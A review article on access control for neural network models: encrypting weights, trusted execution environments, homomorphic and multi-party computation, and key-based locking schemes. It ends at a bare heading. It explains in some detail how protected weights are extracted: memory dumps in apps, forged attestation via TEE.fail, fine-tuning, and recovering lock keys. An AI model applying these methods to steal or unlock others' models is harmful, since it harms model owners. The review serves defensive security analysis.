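# Model access control by encryption, obfuscation and input transformation: protecting parameters and protecting architecture

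## Parameters, architecture and the person who holds the model file

Model access control is a set of techniques that give authorised people good results from a neural network and everyone else poor ones, even those who hold a complete copy of it. Owners want this because training a large network takes a great deal of data, computing time and expertise, but anyone can copy the resulting file. Some techniques encrypt the file or scramble the numbers in it. Others make the network answer correctly only when a secret key accompanies the input, and a few try to hide how the network is built. A technique that protects the network's learned numbers may leave its design unprotected, and vice versa.

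### What a network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in a series of steps called layers. In the notation of *Neural Networks as Matrix Machines*, a textbook chapter, one layer computes h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W is a grid (a matrix) of weights, b is a list of numbers called biases, and σ is a simple non-linear function applied to each result separately. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For example, if a single unit has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2, inputs of 2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Inputs of 0 and 1 give −0.8, which becomes 0. The non-linear step takes little computation but is necessary, because without it any stack of layers could be replaced by a single layer. Language models add an operation called attention,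 which also consists of matrix products and a simple non-linear function.

The parameters are the entries of W and b in every layer, and training sets their values. Many people call all of them "weights", as RAND, an American research organisation, does in its work on securing them. The architecture is what a designer decides before training starts: how many layers there are, how wide each one is, which σ they use and what connects to what. Software also keeps the two apart, as weights and configuration. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the documentation of a widely used programming library, a single command fetches both.

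A model's parameters take up far more storage than the description of its architecture. The size of the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each occupies, so 7 billion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) fill 14 GB. Mistral AI's *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3*, an open model of about that size, has 14.5 GB of weights and a 601-byte configuration file. The configuration file stays small in larger models. For Mistral AI's *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B*, released in 2026, one copy of the weights takes about 134 GB and the configuration 1.92 kB.

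A 699-byte configuration file on Hugging Face describes a model's architecture in a few settings, including 30 layers, 32 attention heads, an internal width of 4,096 and an intermediate width of 11,008. The two widths set the shape of a matrix with about 45 million entries, none of which are in the file. The file can be this short partly because it names a public design, Llama, whose code anyone can read. A new architecture would also need its own code, but that would still take up only kilobytes.

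Whether the architecture is worth protecting seems to depend on the owner. The usual view is that it is not, because owners mostly take a standard design and spend their money on training it. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) also records the opposing view, that a custom design can be what a competitor wants.

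### Who holds the file

The owner trains the network and issues the keys. An authorised user holds the file and a working key. In *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* the authorised user is "semi-honest":

 someone who uses the key as agreed and does not pass it on, but who may take the file apart out of curiosity or commercial interest, converting its format and parsing its raw data to recover the design and the parameters. The unauthorised adversary in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) has the file and no key. This is a convenient way to draw the line. A customer who dissects the product to compete with its owner might also lend out the key, and Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Turn Passive to Active*, a survey of access control, do list collusion between authorised and unauthorised users among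 the attacks to expect.

Lederer and colleagues sort attackers by how they obtained the model. In their "legal copy" scenario, someone buys or downloads the model under a licence and then breaks the terms, for instance by reselling it as a service. In their "illegal copy" scenario, the attacker sends queries to a paid service and trains a copy on the answers, without holding the file. Neither scenario quite covers a person who steals the file. *Authority Backdoor* (2025), which proposes tying a model to one hardware device, includes this person as an insider with illicit access who duplicates a deployed model.

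These attackers start with different things in hand, and a defence against one may be worthless against another:

| Attacker | Has the file | Gets correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed customer who breaks the terms | yes | yes, with a valid key |
| Thief or insider who copies the file | yes | no, if the lock works |
| Outsider who sends queries | no | yes, from the owner's service |

Locking the model file with a key defends against a thief. A customer already has the key, so the owner must also stop the customer from reading the parameters while the model runs. Locking the file does not stop an outsider who queries the owner's service, because the service returns correct answers. Some designs try to stop outsiders as well by checking inputs to the service. *LymphNode* (2026) describes a plug-in that treats every input as unauthorised by default and degrades the result unless the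 input carries a credential.

An attacker with white-box access to a model can see its files and internal values, while one with black-box access sees only its answers to queries. (In work on watermarks, the same terms often describe the access an owner needs to check a suspect model.) Running a model on the customer's own phone or computer gives the customer white-box access by default. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, attacked image classifiers and found that a copy built with the whole model exposed was 4.24 times as accurate as one built from queries alone.

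### Access control and watermarking

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner show that a suspect model came from theirs. A fingerprint, in one sense of the word, is a mark that differs for each customer, so the owner can trace who leaked a copy. Both are reactive because the owner has to suspect misuse, get some access to the suspect model and then prove the case, and the thief can use the model in the meantime. Access control is proactive because it aims to make a stolen copy useless from the start.

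A locked model's bad answers show an attacker that it is protected, whereas a person who holds a watermarked model may not know that the mark exists, as Lederer and colleagues point out. An attacker with a few labelled examples can also try something, check whether accuracy rises and keep whatever helped.

### The 2023 taxonomy

Lederer and colleagues reviewed 36 approaches to protecting machine learning models, and tabulated eleven access control schemes by the asset that each one protects and the way it does so:

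| What the scheme does | Asset | Schemes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypts or obfuscates the parameters | parameters | 5 |
| Adds layers or alters units so that they depend on a key | parameters | 3 |
| Requires inputs that a secret method has transformed | parameters | 2 |
| Obfuscates the structure | architecture | 1 |

The three schemes in the second row modify the architecture to make the parameters useless without a key, but a thief can still read the architecture. Only one of the eleven schemes tries to hide it.

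The same survey recorded what the inventors of each scheme had shown by experiment. For ten schemes, they had shown that the protected model keeps its accuracy for authorised users, and for nine, that accuracy falls for everyone else. For only five had they tested whether the protection survives attempts to remove it, and for four they had measured how much it slows the model. One scheme, by Alam and colleagues, had experiments on all four points. The inventors of the only scheme that protects architecture had measured its accuracy and speed, but the table lists its protective effect as claimed and untested.

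Nearly all of this evidence came from people testing their own schemes. Lederer and colleagues found that most schemes had never been attacked by other researchers, and concluded that nobody could yet estimate how much effort an attacker would need. Xue and colleagues similarly reported that year that existing attacks targeted watermarks and that research on ways around access control was still missing.

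### How to judge a scheme

Authorised accuracy is the easy part. One compares the protected model, with the right key, to the same model without protection.

Unauthorised accuracy is harder to measure, because it depends on how much effort the unauthorised person makes. Maung Maung's doctoral thesis, *A Study on Defense Against Adversarial Examples and Unauthorized Access* (2022), gives unusually complete figures for two schemes that train a network on transformed pictures. In both, the key determines which of the 48 colour values in each small block of pixels to change. One scheme inverts those values, and the other replaces them with random-looking ones. The thesis tests both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, on which guessing scores 10% and the unprotected network scores 95.45%.

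| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Inverted pixels | Replaced pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct key | 93.41 | 92.29 |
| Random wrong key | 12.67 | 18.38 |
| Ordinary pictures, no key | 12.17 | 37.06 |
| Key estimated by trial and error | 37.44 | 80.97 |
| Network retrained on 1,000 pictures | 47.41 | 40.52 |

The fourth row shows that the second scheme is insecure, although both schemes look sound in the first two rows. A replaced pixel carries almost no information, so the network relies on the unchanged pixels, and an attacker can soon locate them by adjusting a guessed key and watching the accuracy. The last row is a fine-tuning attack, in which the attacker ignores the key and trains the stolen network further on a small dataset. An evaluation that reports only random wrong keys is therefore weak evidence of security. Inventors also disagree about how far accuracy must fall. The goal for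 one of the eleven schemes in the 2023 table was a loss of 20 percentage points, which would leave a network that scored 95% with 75%, and many thieves would still find that useful.

Even a low score for an attacker's copy should be compared with the black-box baseline rather than with guessing. This baseline is the accuracy an attacker can reach without a stolen file, by querying the service, downloading a public model and training it on whatever data are available. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the best result that any partial protection can achieve. To measure it, they assumed that the whole model sits inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the device's owner cannot read, and returns only the predicted label. They allowed the attacker public models and a number of queries below 1% of the training data. The partial protections they tested left copies 3.76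 to 3.92 times as accurate as the baseline, close to the 4.24 times for no protection. The label-only assumption suits the apps they had in mind, since all 24 popular Android apps they checked returned just a label. A language model returns whole passages of text, so its baseline probably favours the attacker more.

Protection adds overhead for honest users and the owner. Shielding a whole model in a trusted execution environment can make it about 50 times slower, which is why some schemes shield only part of it. The owner may also face extra work before release. *LymphNode* criticises earlier locking schemes because they need full retraining or lasting access to the original dataset.

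Lederer and colleagues noticed that most inventors of these methods never discuss how to manage or revoke keys, although the usual scenario puts the model on the customer's premises. If every customer has the same key, one leaked key unlocks every copy, and the owner cannot cut off one customer without cutting off all of them. Xue and colleagues therefore add criteria about users, namely whether each has a unique identity, how many the scheme supports, and whether an attacker can forge an identity. By their count, eight of seventeen existing methods could tell one authorised user from another.

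Models also change after release, and a key made for one version may not protect the next. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) presents a method that uses a chosen subset of the weights as the key and confines all later updates to that subset, so the owner does not have to lock the model again after each update. In its experiments, unauthorised users reached 1.02% accuracy on CIFAR-100, about chance level for a hundred classes, compared with as much as 87.01% under earlier key-based schemes.

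### Why only the key should need to be secret

August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six principles for military ciphers in 1883. The second is that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, that a system's security must depend only on the choice of its keys and everyone may know the rest. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system".

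Any secret may leak, so a designer should have few of them and make each easy to replace. A key is short, and the owner can issue a new one. A method is longer and harder to replace. Every copy of the software contains it, many people handle it, and once one person works it out and publishes it, every model that relied on it is exposed. A fair test of access control therefore gives the attacker the algorithm, the code and the locked file, and withholds only the key. The trial-and-error attack in the table above is such a test, since it works only for someone who knows how the pictures are transformed. Xue and colleagues list resistance to such informed, or adaptive, attacks among their criteria and call them the worst case.

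Parameters fit this principle reasonably well, because an owner can encrypt them or make them depend on a key. An architecture hidden by obfuscation fits badly, because there is usually no key and the secret is the design itself, which the owner cannot replace without training a new model. The design also takes a few kilobytes at most to describe, and is often a variation on a public one. Zhang and colleagues assume that their attacker can infer the protected model's architecture, or an equivalent one, from its outputs or from the parts left exposed.

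## Encrypting the parameters in storage and during computation

Ordinary encryption meets Kerckhoffs' principle, but it protects a model's weights only until they are decrypted. A processor has to multiply inputs by the real weights, so they have to be somewhere on the device while the model runs.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

An owner who ships a model inside a phone app can protect the file in five steps:

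1. Encrypt the file with a symmetric cipher, in which one key both encrypts and decrypts. The usual choice is AES.
2. Put the encrypted file in the app, or have the app download it later.
3. When the app starts, check its licence or the identity of the device.
4. If the check succeeds, release the key.
5. Decrypt the file into memory, where a software library reads the weights and runs the network.

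The first four steps can work perfectly. AES is fast. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that one core of a server processor handles nearly 14 GB per second, so the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about a second to decrypt. AES is also strong. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack, but it works only on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher and affects no production system. Key delivery in step 4 usually relies on public-key cryptography. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm and does not imply that anyone is intercepting model keys today, but it is a reason to move key delivery to the newer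 post-quantum standards soon.

Step 5 removes the protection against anyone who controls the device. File encryption leaves the model readable in memory throughout its use, as the OpenMLSys textbook chapter *Security Protection of Models* explains. A phone's owner can gain privileged access to the phone and attach a tool such as Frida, which inserts code into a running app. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) points out that most apps run their models with one of a few libraries, most of them open source. An attacker can therefore look up the function that loads a model and copy whatever the app passes to it.

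### What studies of real apps found

In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues made the first large measurement of how app makers protect models stored on phones. They collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning models on the phone. To spot encrypted model files, they measured each file's entropy, or how random its bytes are. Encrypted files have almost 8 bits of entropy per byte, the maximum, while most unencrypted model files had between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 of the apps (41%) had no protection, so anyone could unpack the app and copy the model. Google Play had the lowest rate of protection, at 26% of its machine learning apps, compared with 66% in the store 360 Mobile Assistant.

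The researchers then attacked the encrypted models, acting as someone who installs an app on their own phone. Their tool copies large blocks of memory just before the app frees them. By then the app has decrypted the whole model, and since only a few functions free memory, the tool has few places to watch. It recognises a model by layer names such as "conv1" or, failing that, by a block the same size as the encrypted file. The attack was deliberately simple, and it recovered models from 66% of the protected apps they tried. It found readable copies in memory even in some apps whose owners had encrypted the file several times or had also encrypted the app's code.

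The 18 distinct models recovered in this way were used in 347 apps, because many app makers buy the same face-recognition or document-reading models from the same suppliers. Some suppliers release the key only after checking the app's licence, but the licences leaked too. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one licence used by 12 companies.

Those figures are now more than six years old. In *SoK*, a review with new experiments, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeated both measurements on about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 to 2023. They found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. Plaintext models made up 48.81% of the total and 33.83% of the distinct ones. These percentages count models rather than apps, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier 41%, but they give no sign that the problem is going away. The share of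 models that the researchers could simply copy rose over the four years. Decryption speed is a poor reason to leave models unencrypted, since a Pixel 6 phone decrypted a 1 MB model in 0.02 seconds.

Their attempt to copy decrypted models from memory was much less successful. Only 27 distinct encrypted models were in formats that the tool from 2020 could read, and they recovered nothing usable from the ten they picked at random. Some apps resisted the inserted code, some never ran their model, and others first required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account. The tool also had difficulty locating the start and end of a model in memory. Ten models is a small sample, and none of the obstacles is cryptographic. An attacker with more time and the required bank account would get past several of them.

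An attacker can also use a model without finding it in memory. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), another review, describes DeMistify, a tool that finds the functions through which an app uses its model and writes scripts to call them directly. The attacker doesn't need to understand the model's format, and the scripts can also bypass licence checks. DeMistify reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%. Some of those apps presumably had no protection, so the figure probably overstates how often the tool defeats encryption.

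Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security on phones, still call model stealing far from trivial, because developers may write their own encryption and their own software for running models. That seems right about the effort involved, since each new attacker needs some days or weeks to reverse engineer a home-made format. But the protection depends on keeping the format's design secret, which Kerckhoffs warned against.

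Large companies do not always encrypt their models either. Guyomard and colleagues, who work for the security vendor Skyld AI, examined SafetyCore, a Google service for Android that detects nudity in pictures so that the messaging app can blur them. On a Pixel 6 they found its model unencrypted, and recognised it by the letters "TFL3" near the start of the file, which mark a standard Google format. The file stored each weight as an 8-bit whole number, which saves space and also stops the usual attack methods from working. But the file also holds the scale s and offset z needed to recover an approximate weight, w ≈ s(q − z), where q is the stored number. With the restored model they could alter pictures to evade the filter. Google may never have regarded these weights as a trade secret, but being able to read them was enough to make this attack possible.

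Ordinary computers now receive much larger model files. According to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), Chrome by default downloads a multi-gigabyte file containing Gemini Nano, Google's small language model.

### Running the whole model in protected hardware

An owner can close the gap at step 5 by having the device run the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The main TEE on phones is Arm's TrustZone, which at first suited neural networks poorly. Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the machine learning apps used the phone's graphics chip, which code inside a TEE could not easily reach. *TZ-LLM*, a 2025 design, addresses the harder problem of protecting a whole language model in TrustZone. One of its test models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 8 bits per weight, needs about 8 GB for its weights, a large part of a phone's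 memory. Many designs instead keep a small part of the model in the TEE and send the rest, disguised, to an ordinary GPU.

Intel and AMD server processors can now run a confidential virtual machine, a complete simulated computer whose memory the chip encrypts with keys that the host's operating system never holds. Nvidia has extended this protection to its data-centre GPUs, beginning with the H100. The weights travel to the GPU over an encrypted link, and the GPU then computes on them at full speed, which avoids the roughly 50-fold slowdown of a TEE that does all the arithmetic on a CPU.

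An owner who sends weights to such a machine needs evidence that it is protected, since a program could easily pretend to be. Attestation provides this evidence through signed reports. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a digest of the software it loads and signs the digest with a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces a similar report on its firmware and settings. The virtual machine must also check the GPU's report, because the operator chooses which GPU to attach, and *PAL*M* (2026) treats the connection between them as untrusted until that check succeeds. The model's owner then compares the reports with the software and settings they expect and sends the decryption key if everything matches. In the five steps above, attestation replaces the licence check.

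Several groups have measured the overhead of this protection. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, tested the H100 at ETH Zurich. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential computing vendor Confidential.ai, tested Nvidia's newer B200 by running the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. The first row below comes from ETH Zurich and the others from the vendor.

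| Task | GPUs | Loss of speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generating text | H100 | 4–8% |
| Generating text, unmodified software | one B200 | 35–39% |
| Generating text, adapted software | one B200 | under 1% |
| Generating text, 229-billion-parameter model | four B200s | about 1.5% |
| Generating text, 229-billion-parameter model | eight B200s | about 3% |
| Training | eight B200s | 10–13% |

Protection slows unmodified software much more than adapted software because each command from the processor to the GPU now crosses an encrypted channel and takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. The GPU's arithmetic is as fast as before. Asad and Grunseid built a test that imitates one step of text generation, with about 181 commands. Protection lengthened the step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds, and the slower commands account for about 2.2 of the extra 3.7 milliseconds. When they bundled the commands,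 the step took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it. Traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, so protection still slows training on eight of them substantially. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the H200, Nvidia's intermediate chip: the penalty shrinks as the GPU gets more work per command.

Companies can already rent machines with this protection. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud offers confidential machines with H100 GPUs. Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all promoting confidential computing for AI by 2024, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. Much of the demand comes from customers who want to hide their data from the cloud provider, but an AI developer can use the same machines to hide weights from the provider. Chrapek and Copik mention both motives. A developer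 could also put such a machine on a customer's premises, but would then have to protect the weights from the hardware's owner.

### Attacks that extract the hardware's secrets

Attackers have good reason to target attestation, because anyone who obtains a chip's signing key can sign false reports. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from current Intel and AMD server chips. It uses an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and records all the data passing through. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

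The recorded data are encrypted, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that server chips use deterministic memory encryption, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. An attacker who sees a ciphertext repeat knows that the value has repeated. If a piece of memory can hold only a few possible values, the attacker can build a dictionary that translates ciphertexts back into values, and use it to follow secret computations. An older Intel design for ordinary PCs resisted this because its encryption varied with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) also links the problem to changes made when TEEs moved from PCs to servers.

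With this method they extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they then forged an Intel report with nonsensical contents, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. They also used stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's GPU protection, so that an AI workload could run without a TEE while appearing to have one. A model's owner could therefore check every signature correctly, send the decryption key as planned and still deliver the model to an unprotected machine, so the attacker would not need to break the encryption of the weights.

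Two related attacks on older memory, Wiretap and Battering RAM, had appeared shortly before. Battering RAM uses an interposer to make several addresses point to one physical location. Neither manufacturer intends to defend against this kind of attack. Intel (2025) said that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope after TEE.fail, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same and announces no mitigation. A real fix would require changing the encryption circuits inside the processor, so chips already in use will probably stay vulnerable.

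A guarded data centre is a reasonable defence against interposers, as *TEE Anchor* argues, since someone has to open the machine to fit one. Guards do not stop software attacks, such as the one *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes on EPYC Milan, a generation of AMD server processors. The attacker exploits a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware to run code on the small security processor inside the chip, then uses a second flaw to extract the secret seed from which the chip derives the key that signs its attestation reports. An attacker may therefore already have the seed of a Milan machine that attests to fully updated firmware, and the owner of the weights has no obvious way to tell.

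Other attacks target the weights themselves. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing changes in encrypted memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, includes electromagnetic emissions and caches among the known leaks from GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's confidential mode disables the GPU's precise timers and profiling tools, which could otherwise reveal what the protected code is doing.

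The value of this protection depends on whom the owner fears. Against a curious administrator at a large cloud company, confidential GPUs seem worthwhile because they slow computation by only a few per cent, provided the chips are not of a generation with a known software flaw. For a customer who keeps the machine in their own building, the main obstacles to extracting the parameters are the price of an interposer and the skill to use it.

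### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption would remove step 5. It lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and whoever holds the key decrypts only the result.

The single unit described earlier, with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2, makes a convenient example. The encryption works on whole numbers, so the owner multiplies the weights by 10 and the bias by 100, which gives 5, −10 and 20. The owner encrypts these and hands over E(5), E(−10) and E(20). In the Paillier scheme, a well-known method, multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them, and raising a ciphertext to a power k multiplies the number inside by k:

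E(a) · E(b) = E(a + b)

E(a)^k = E(k · a)

(Encryption includes some randomness, so the equals sign means that both sides decrypt to the same number.) The user has plain inputs of 2 and 0.5, which become 20 and 5 when multiplied by 10, and computes

E(5)^20 · E(−10)^5 · E(20) = E(100 − 50 + 20) = E(70).

The key holder decrypts this to 70 and divides by 100 to undo the scaling, which gives 0.7, the same answer as before. The user has done the computation without seeing any of the weights.

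The user cannot hold the key, because the key that decrypts E(70) also decrypts E(5). The owner therefore has to decrypt on their own server or inside a protected chip on the user's device, which brings back the problems of the previous section on a smaller scale. Returning the raw sums to the user is also unsafe. A user who enters 0 and 0 gets 0.2, which is the bias. Inputs of 1 and 0 give 0.7, so the first weight is 0.5, and inputs of 0 and 1 give −0.8, so the second is −1. These three queries reveal all the unit's parameters, and a unit with 4,096 inputs would need only 4,097. The user should therefore see no more than the network's final answer.

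The ReLU, a non-linear step, compares a number with zero, but homomorphic schemes support only additions and, in the more powerful versions, multiplications. Designers can approximate the ReLU with a polynomial, which requires many slow encrypted multiplications, or send each sum back to the key holder, which adds a round trip for every layer. Transformers, the networks behind language models, have non-linear steps throughout, including in attention.

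The main objection to computing with encrypted parameters is that it is slow. A 7-billion-parameter language model does roughly one multiplication per weight for every token, or piece of a word, that it writes. If each encrypted multiplication took one microsecond, one token would take almost two hours. Practical schemes are much faster than this estimate because they pack many numbers into one ciphertext, but the overhead is still large enough that inventors have encrypted only part of a network.

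Multi-party computation divides each weight among several computers so that none of them knows it. The owner could split the weight 5 into 17 and −12 and give one number to each of two computers. With an input of 20, the first computes 340 and the second −240, which add up to the correct product, 100. If the input is also secret, the computers have to exchange messages for each multiplication, and even more for each ReLU. *PUMA* (2023) reports that three computers needed about five minutes to produce one token from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Newer systems are probably faster, but a GPU running the model without this protection produces dozens of tokens a second.

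The protection also fails if the computers pool their shares, so the customer must not control all of them. As with homomorphic encryption, the owner or someone the owner trusts has to take part in every query. An owner who must be online anyway could instead run the model and sell the answers. Compared with that, the extra overhead mainly keeps the user's inputs private. OpenMLSys adds that neither method hides the model's structure.

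### Which layers to encrypt

Encrypting a whole network this way is too slow, so the owner has to choose which part to encrypt, and researchers disagree about the choice. Lederer and colleagues describe a scheme by Gomez and co-authors that encrypts the last layers homomorphically, on the grounds that the layers the owner trains last are the most valuable. Fan and co-authors argue for encrypting the first layers, which turn raw data into useful features such as edges and textures in a picture. They consider these layers more valuable, especially if the training data are private and the features differ from those of networks trained on standard public datasets.

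Whether to encrypt the first or the last layers can depend on how the owner trained the network. Many owners take a public network and retrain only its last layers for their own task. The last layers then hold all of the owner's work, and encrypting the first layers would protect only parameters that anyone can download. An owner who trained the whole network on private data has more reason to encrypt the first layers. The last layers are often small, and a thief who has the rest in plaintext can train replacements on a modest set of labelled examples, but rebuilding the first layers would take far more data.

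Encrypting only the last layer has another weakness if that layer is a plain weighted sum. A thief can run the unencrypted layers to get the encrypted layer's exact inputs. If the product also returns that layer's raw scores, the thief can solve for the weights, as in the three-query example above. Returning only the predicted label makes this much harder.

The best choice may also vary with the design of the network. Lederer and colleagues report that Lin and co-authors scrambled the positions of weights in a few layers instead of encrypting them homomorphically, and had to search for the most effective combination of layers because scrambling some layers gives much less protection than scrambling others.

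## Networks that work only with a secret key

Decrypting an AES-encrypted model file with the wrong key produces gibberish that no program will load as a model. The layers that Lin and co-authors scrambled load with any key, but the network gives bad answers unless the key is right. Researchers call this locking, a term from chip design, where engineers add key bits to a circuit so that a factory that copies the layout gets a chip that computes the wrong results.

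Locking requires much less computation than homomorphic encryption, because an authorised device can undo the lock with a few simple operations. It is also weaker, because a thief can keep testing changes to the locked network, and the locked file often contains most of the true parameters. If a thief uses some training data to recover the network, the fair baseline for the result is a new network trained from scratch on the same data.

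### Locking the parameters after training

Deep-Lock, which Alam and co-authors proposed in 2020, locks every parameter separately. A key schedule, a procedure for stretching one short master key into a long series of keys, produces a key k for each parameter w. The owner combines the two with exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 wherever two bits differ, and looks up the result in a fixed substitution table S:

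c = S(w ⊕ k)

To lock a weight w, the scheme XORs it with a key k and replaces the result using the AES substitution table S. For example, if the weight is the byte 70 and its key is 181, their XOR is 243, which the table replaces with 13, the value stored in the locked file. An authorised user recovers the weight from the stored value c by reversing both steps, w = S⁻¹(c) ⊕ k.

With the right key, this restores the original network exactly. With a wrong one, the small image classifiers that Alam and co-authors tested did no better than random guessing. The owner can lock a finished network without retraining it, and can replace the key or give each customer a differently locked copy. But the device has to unlock the parameters for every query, which more than doubled the time per prediction. *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* (2021) proposes a lighter keyed scheme for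 the neural processors in phones, which also needs no special training.

Deep-Lock's substitution table adds little security on its own, because it is public and a thief can undo it. That leaves w ⊕ k, which is safe only if the keys are unpredictable. The AES key schedule is a poor source of such keys, because anyone who knows one complete 16-byte round key can compute all the others. If a lock uses the schedule unchanged, a thief who knows the right 16 consecutive weights can work out the master key. The thief may know these weights if the owner reused layers unchanged from a public network. A proper stream cipher would avoid the problem.

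Chaotic weights, the scheme of Lin and co-authors, keep every value and change only its position. A chaotic map is a simple rule that quickly mixes up neighbouring points. In one well-known example, Arnold's cat map, the entry in row x and column y of an N × N grid moves to

(x + y, x + 2y) mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. On a 4 × 4 grid, the entry at (1, 2) moves to (3, 1). The owner repeats the move a secret number of times. As Lederer and colleagues explain, the outputs of a scrambled layer come out in the wrong order, so the next layer receives the wrong numbers. The average and spread of the weights stay the same, which makes the lock hard to detect.

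Lin and colleagues aimed for an accuracy loss of only 20 percentage points. They argue that unlocking is fast because only a few layers need it, and safe because the chip can unlock each layer by itself. Xue and colleagues caution that this kind of encryption may reduce accuracy or add a lot of overhead. Security also depends on how many orders the key can produce. A layer with 64 outputs has about 10^89 possible orders, but the plain cat map on a 64 × 64 grid returns to its starting point within 192 repetitions, so a thief could try them all. A secure scheme needs secret settings that produce far more orders.

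In AdvParams (2021), Mingfu Xue, who also led the survey by Xue and colleagues, altered only a few dozen parameters. For each parameter, Xue and co-authors computed the slope g of the loss, a measure of the network's error, and picked the parameters where the slope was steepest. They then moved each of these in the direction that increases the error:

w′ = w + αg

Here α scales the change to the usual range of weights in that layer, so the altered value doesn't stand out. The key is the list of positions and changes, and an authorised user unlocks the network in almost no time by subtracting the changes. Altering 23 to 48 parameters, out of hundreds of thousands or more, cut accuracy by over 80% on three small image datasets.

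However, a thief with some labelled pictures can also compute the slopes and move the steepest parameters the other way. When Xue and co-authors tried this, accuracy recovered to between 56% and 64%. A more determined thief would probably do better, since over 99.9% of the parameters are unchanged. SCCH (2024), an Austrian software research centre with its own scheme for tying a network to one machine, calls fine-tuning a major threat to partially encrypted networks.

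*CoreLocker* (2024) also locks a small part of the network, a chosen set of neurons. The owner chooses how much performance the locked network loses, so that a free version works moderately well and a key restores full performance. But the free version gives a thief a working network to improve.

### Flipping the sign of a neuron

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, introduced hardware-protected neural networks, or HPNN. The owner chooses a key, trains the network with it and publishes the result for anyone to download. Authorised users have a chip with the key inside. In a locked neuron, a key bit K decides whether the chip reverses the sign of the weighted sum:

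z = (−1)^K (w · x + b)

The unit from the earlier examples has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2, so inputs of 2 and 0.5 give 0.7. Someone with the wrong key bit gets −0.7, which the ReLU turns into 0.

The overhead for authorised users is very small. A chip can reverse a sign with XOR gates in the same step that computes the sum. Each arithmetic unit stores one key bit and applies it to all the neurons it processes, so a key of under a thousand bits can serve a network with millions of neurons. With the key, accuracy stays about the same as in an unprotected network. Chakraborty and co-authors found that accuracy without the key fell by 73.22 to 80.17 percentage points, depending on the network and dataset.

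But reversing the sign of a sum is the same as negating the neuron's weights and bias:

−(w · x + b) = (−w) · x + (−b)

A chip with K = 1 and the weights above computes the same output as an ordinary chip with weights −0.5 and 1 and a bias of −0.2, so the thief needs only the list of rows to negate, not the special chip.

Training with the key doesn't make this list any harder to find, because starting weights are random and as likely to be positive as negative, and each training step on a flipped neuron mirrors the step on an ordinary one. An owner could get an equally strong lock by training the network normally and then negating some rows of its weights at random.

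The lock therefore hides one bit per locked neuron, while a neuron with 4,096 inputs and 16-bit weights has about 65,000 bits of visible weights. Each neuron divides its possible inputs into two halves, one where the ReLU lets the sum through and one where it outputs zero. The thief knows the exact boundary between the halves but not which half is which.

Someone with labelled data can exploit this by freezing every weight, giving each locked neuron an adjustable multiplier between −1 and 1, and training only the multipliers. For a 128-bit key, that means finding 128 numbers instead of millions. An early study, *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks* (Pasquini, 2020), found that someone with a network's parameters could extract key bits with relatively little effort, though the key in that network was a defence against malicious attacks rather than theft.

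### Finding the key with a working chip

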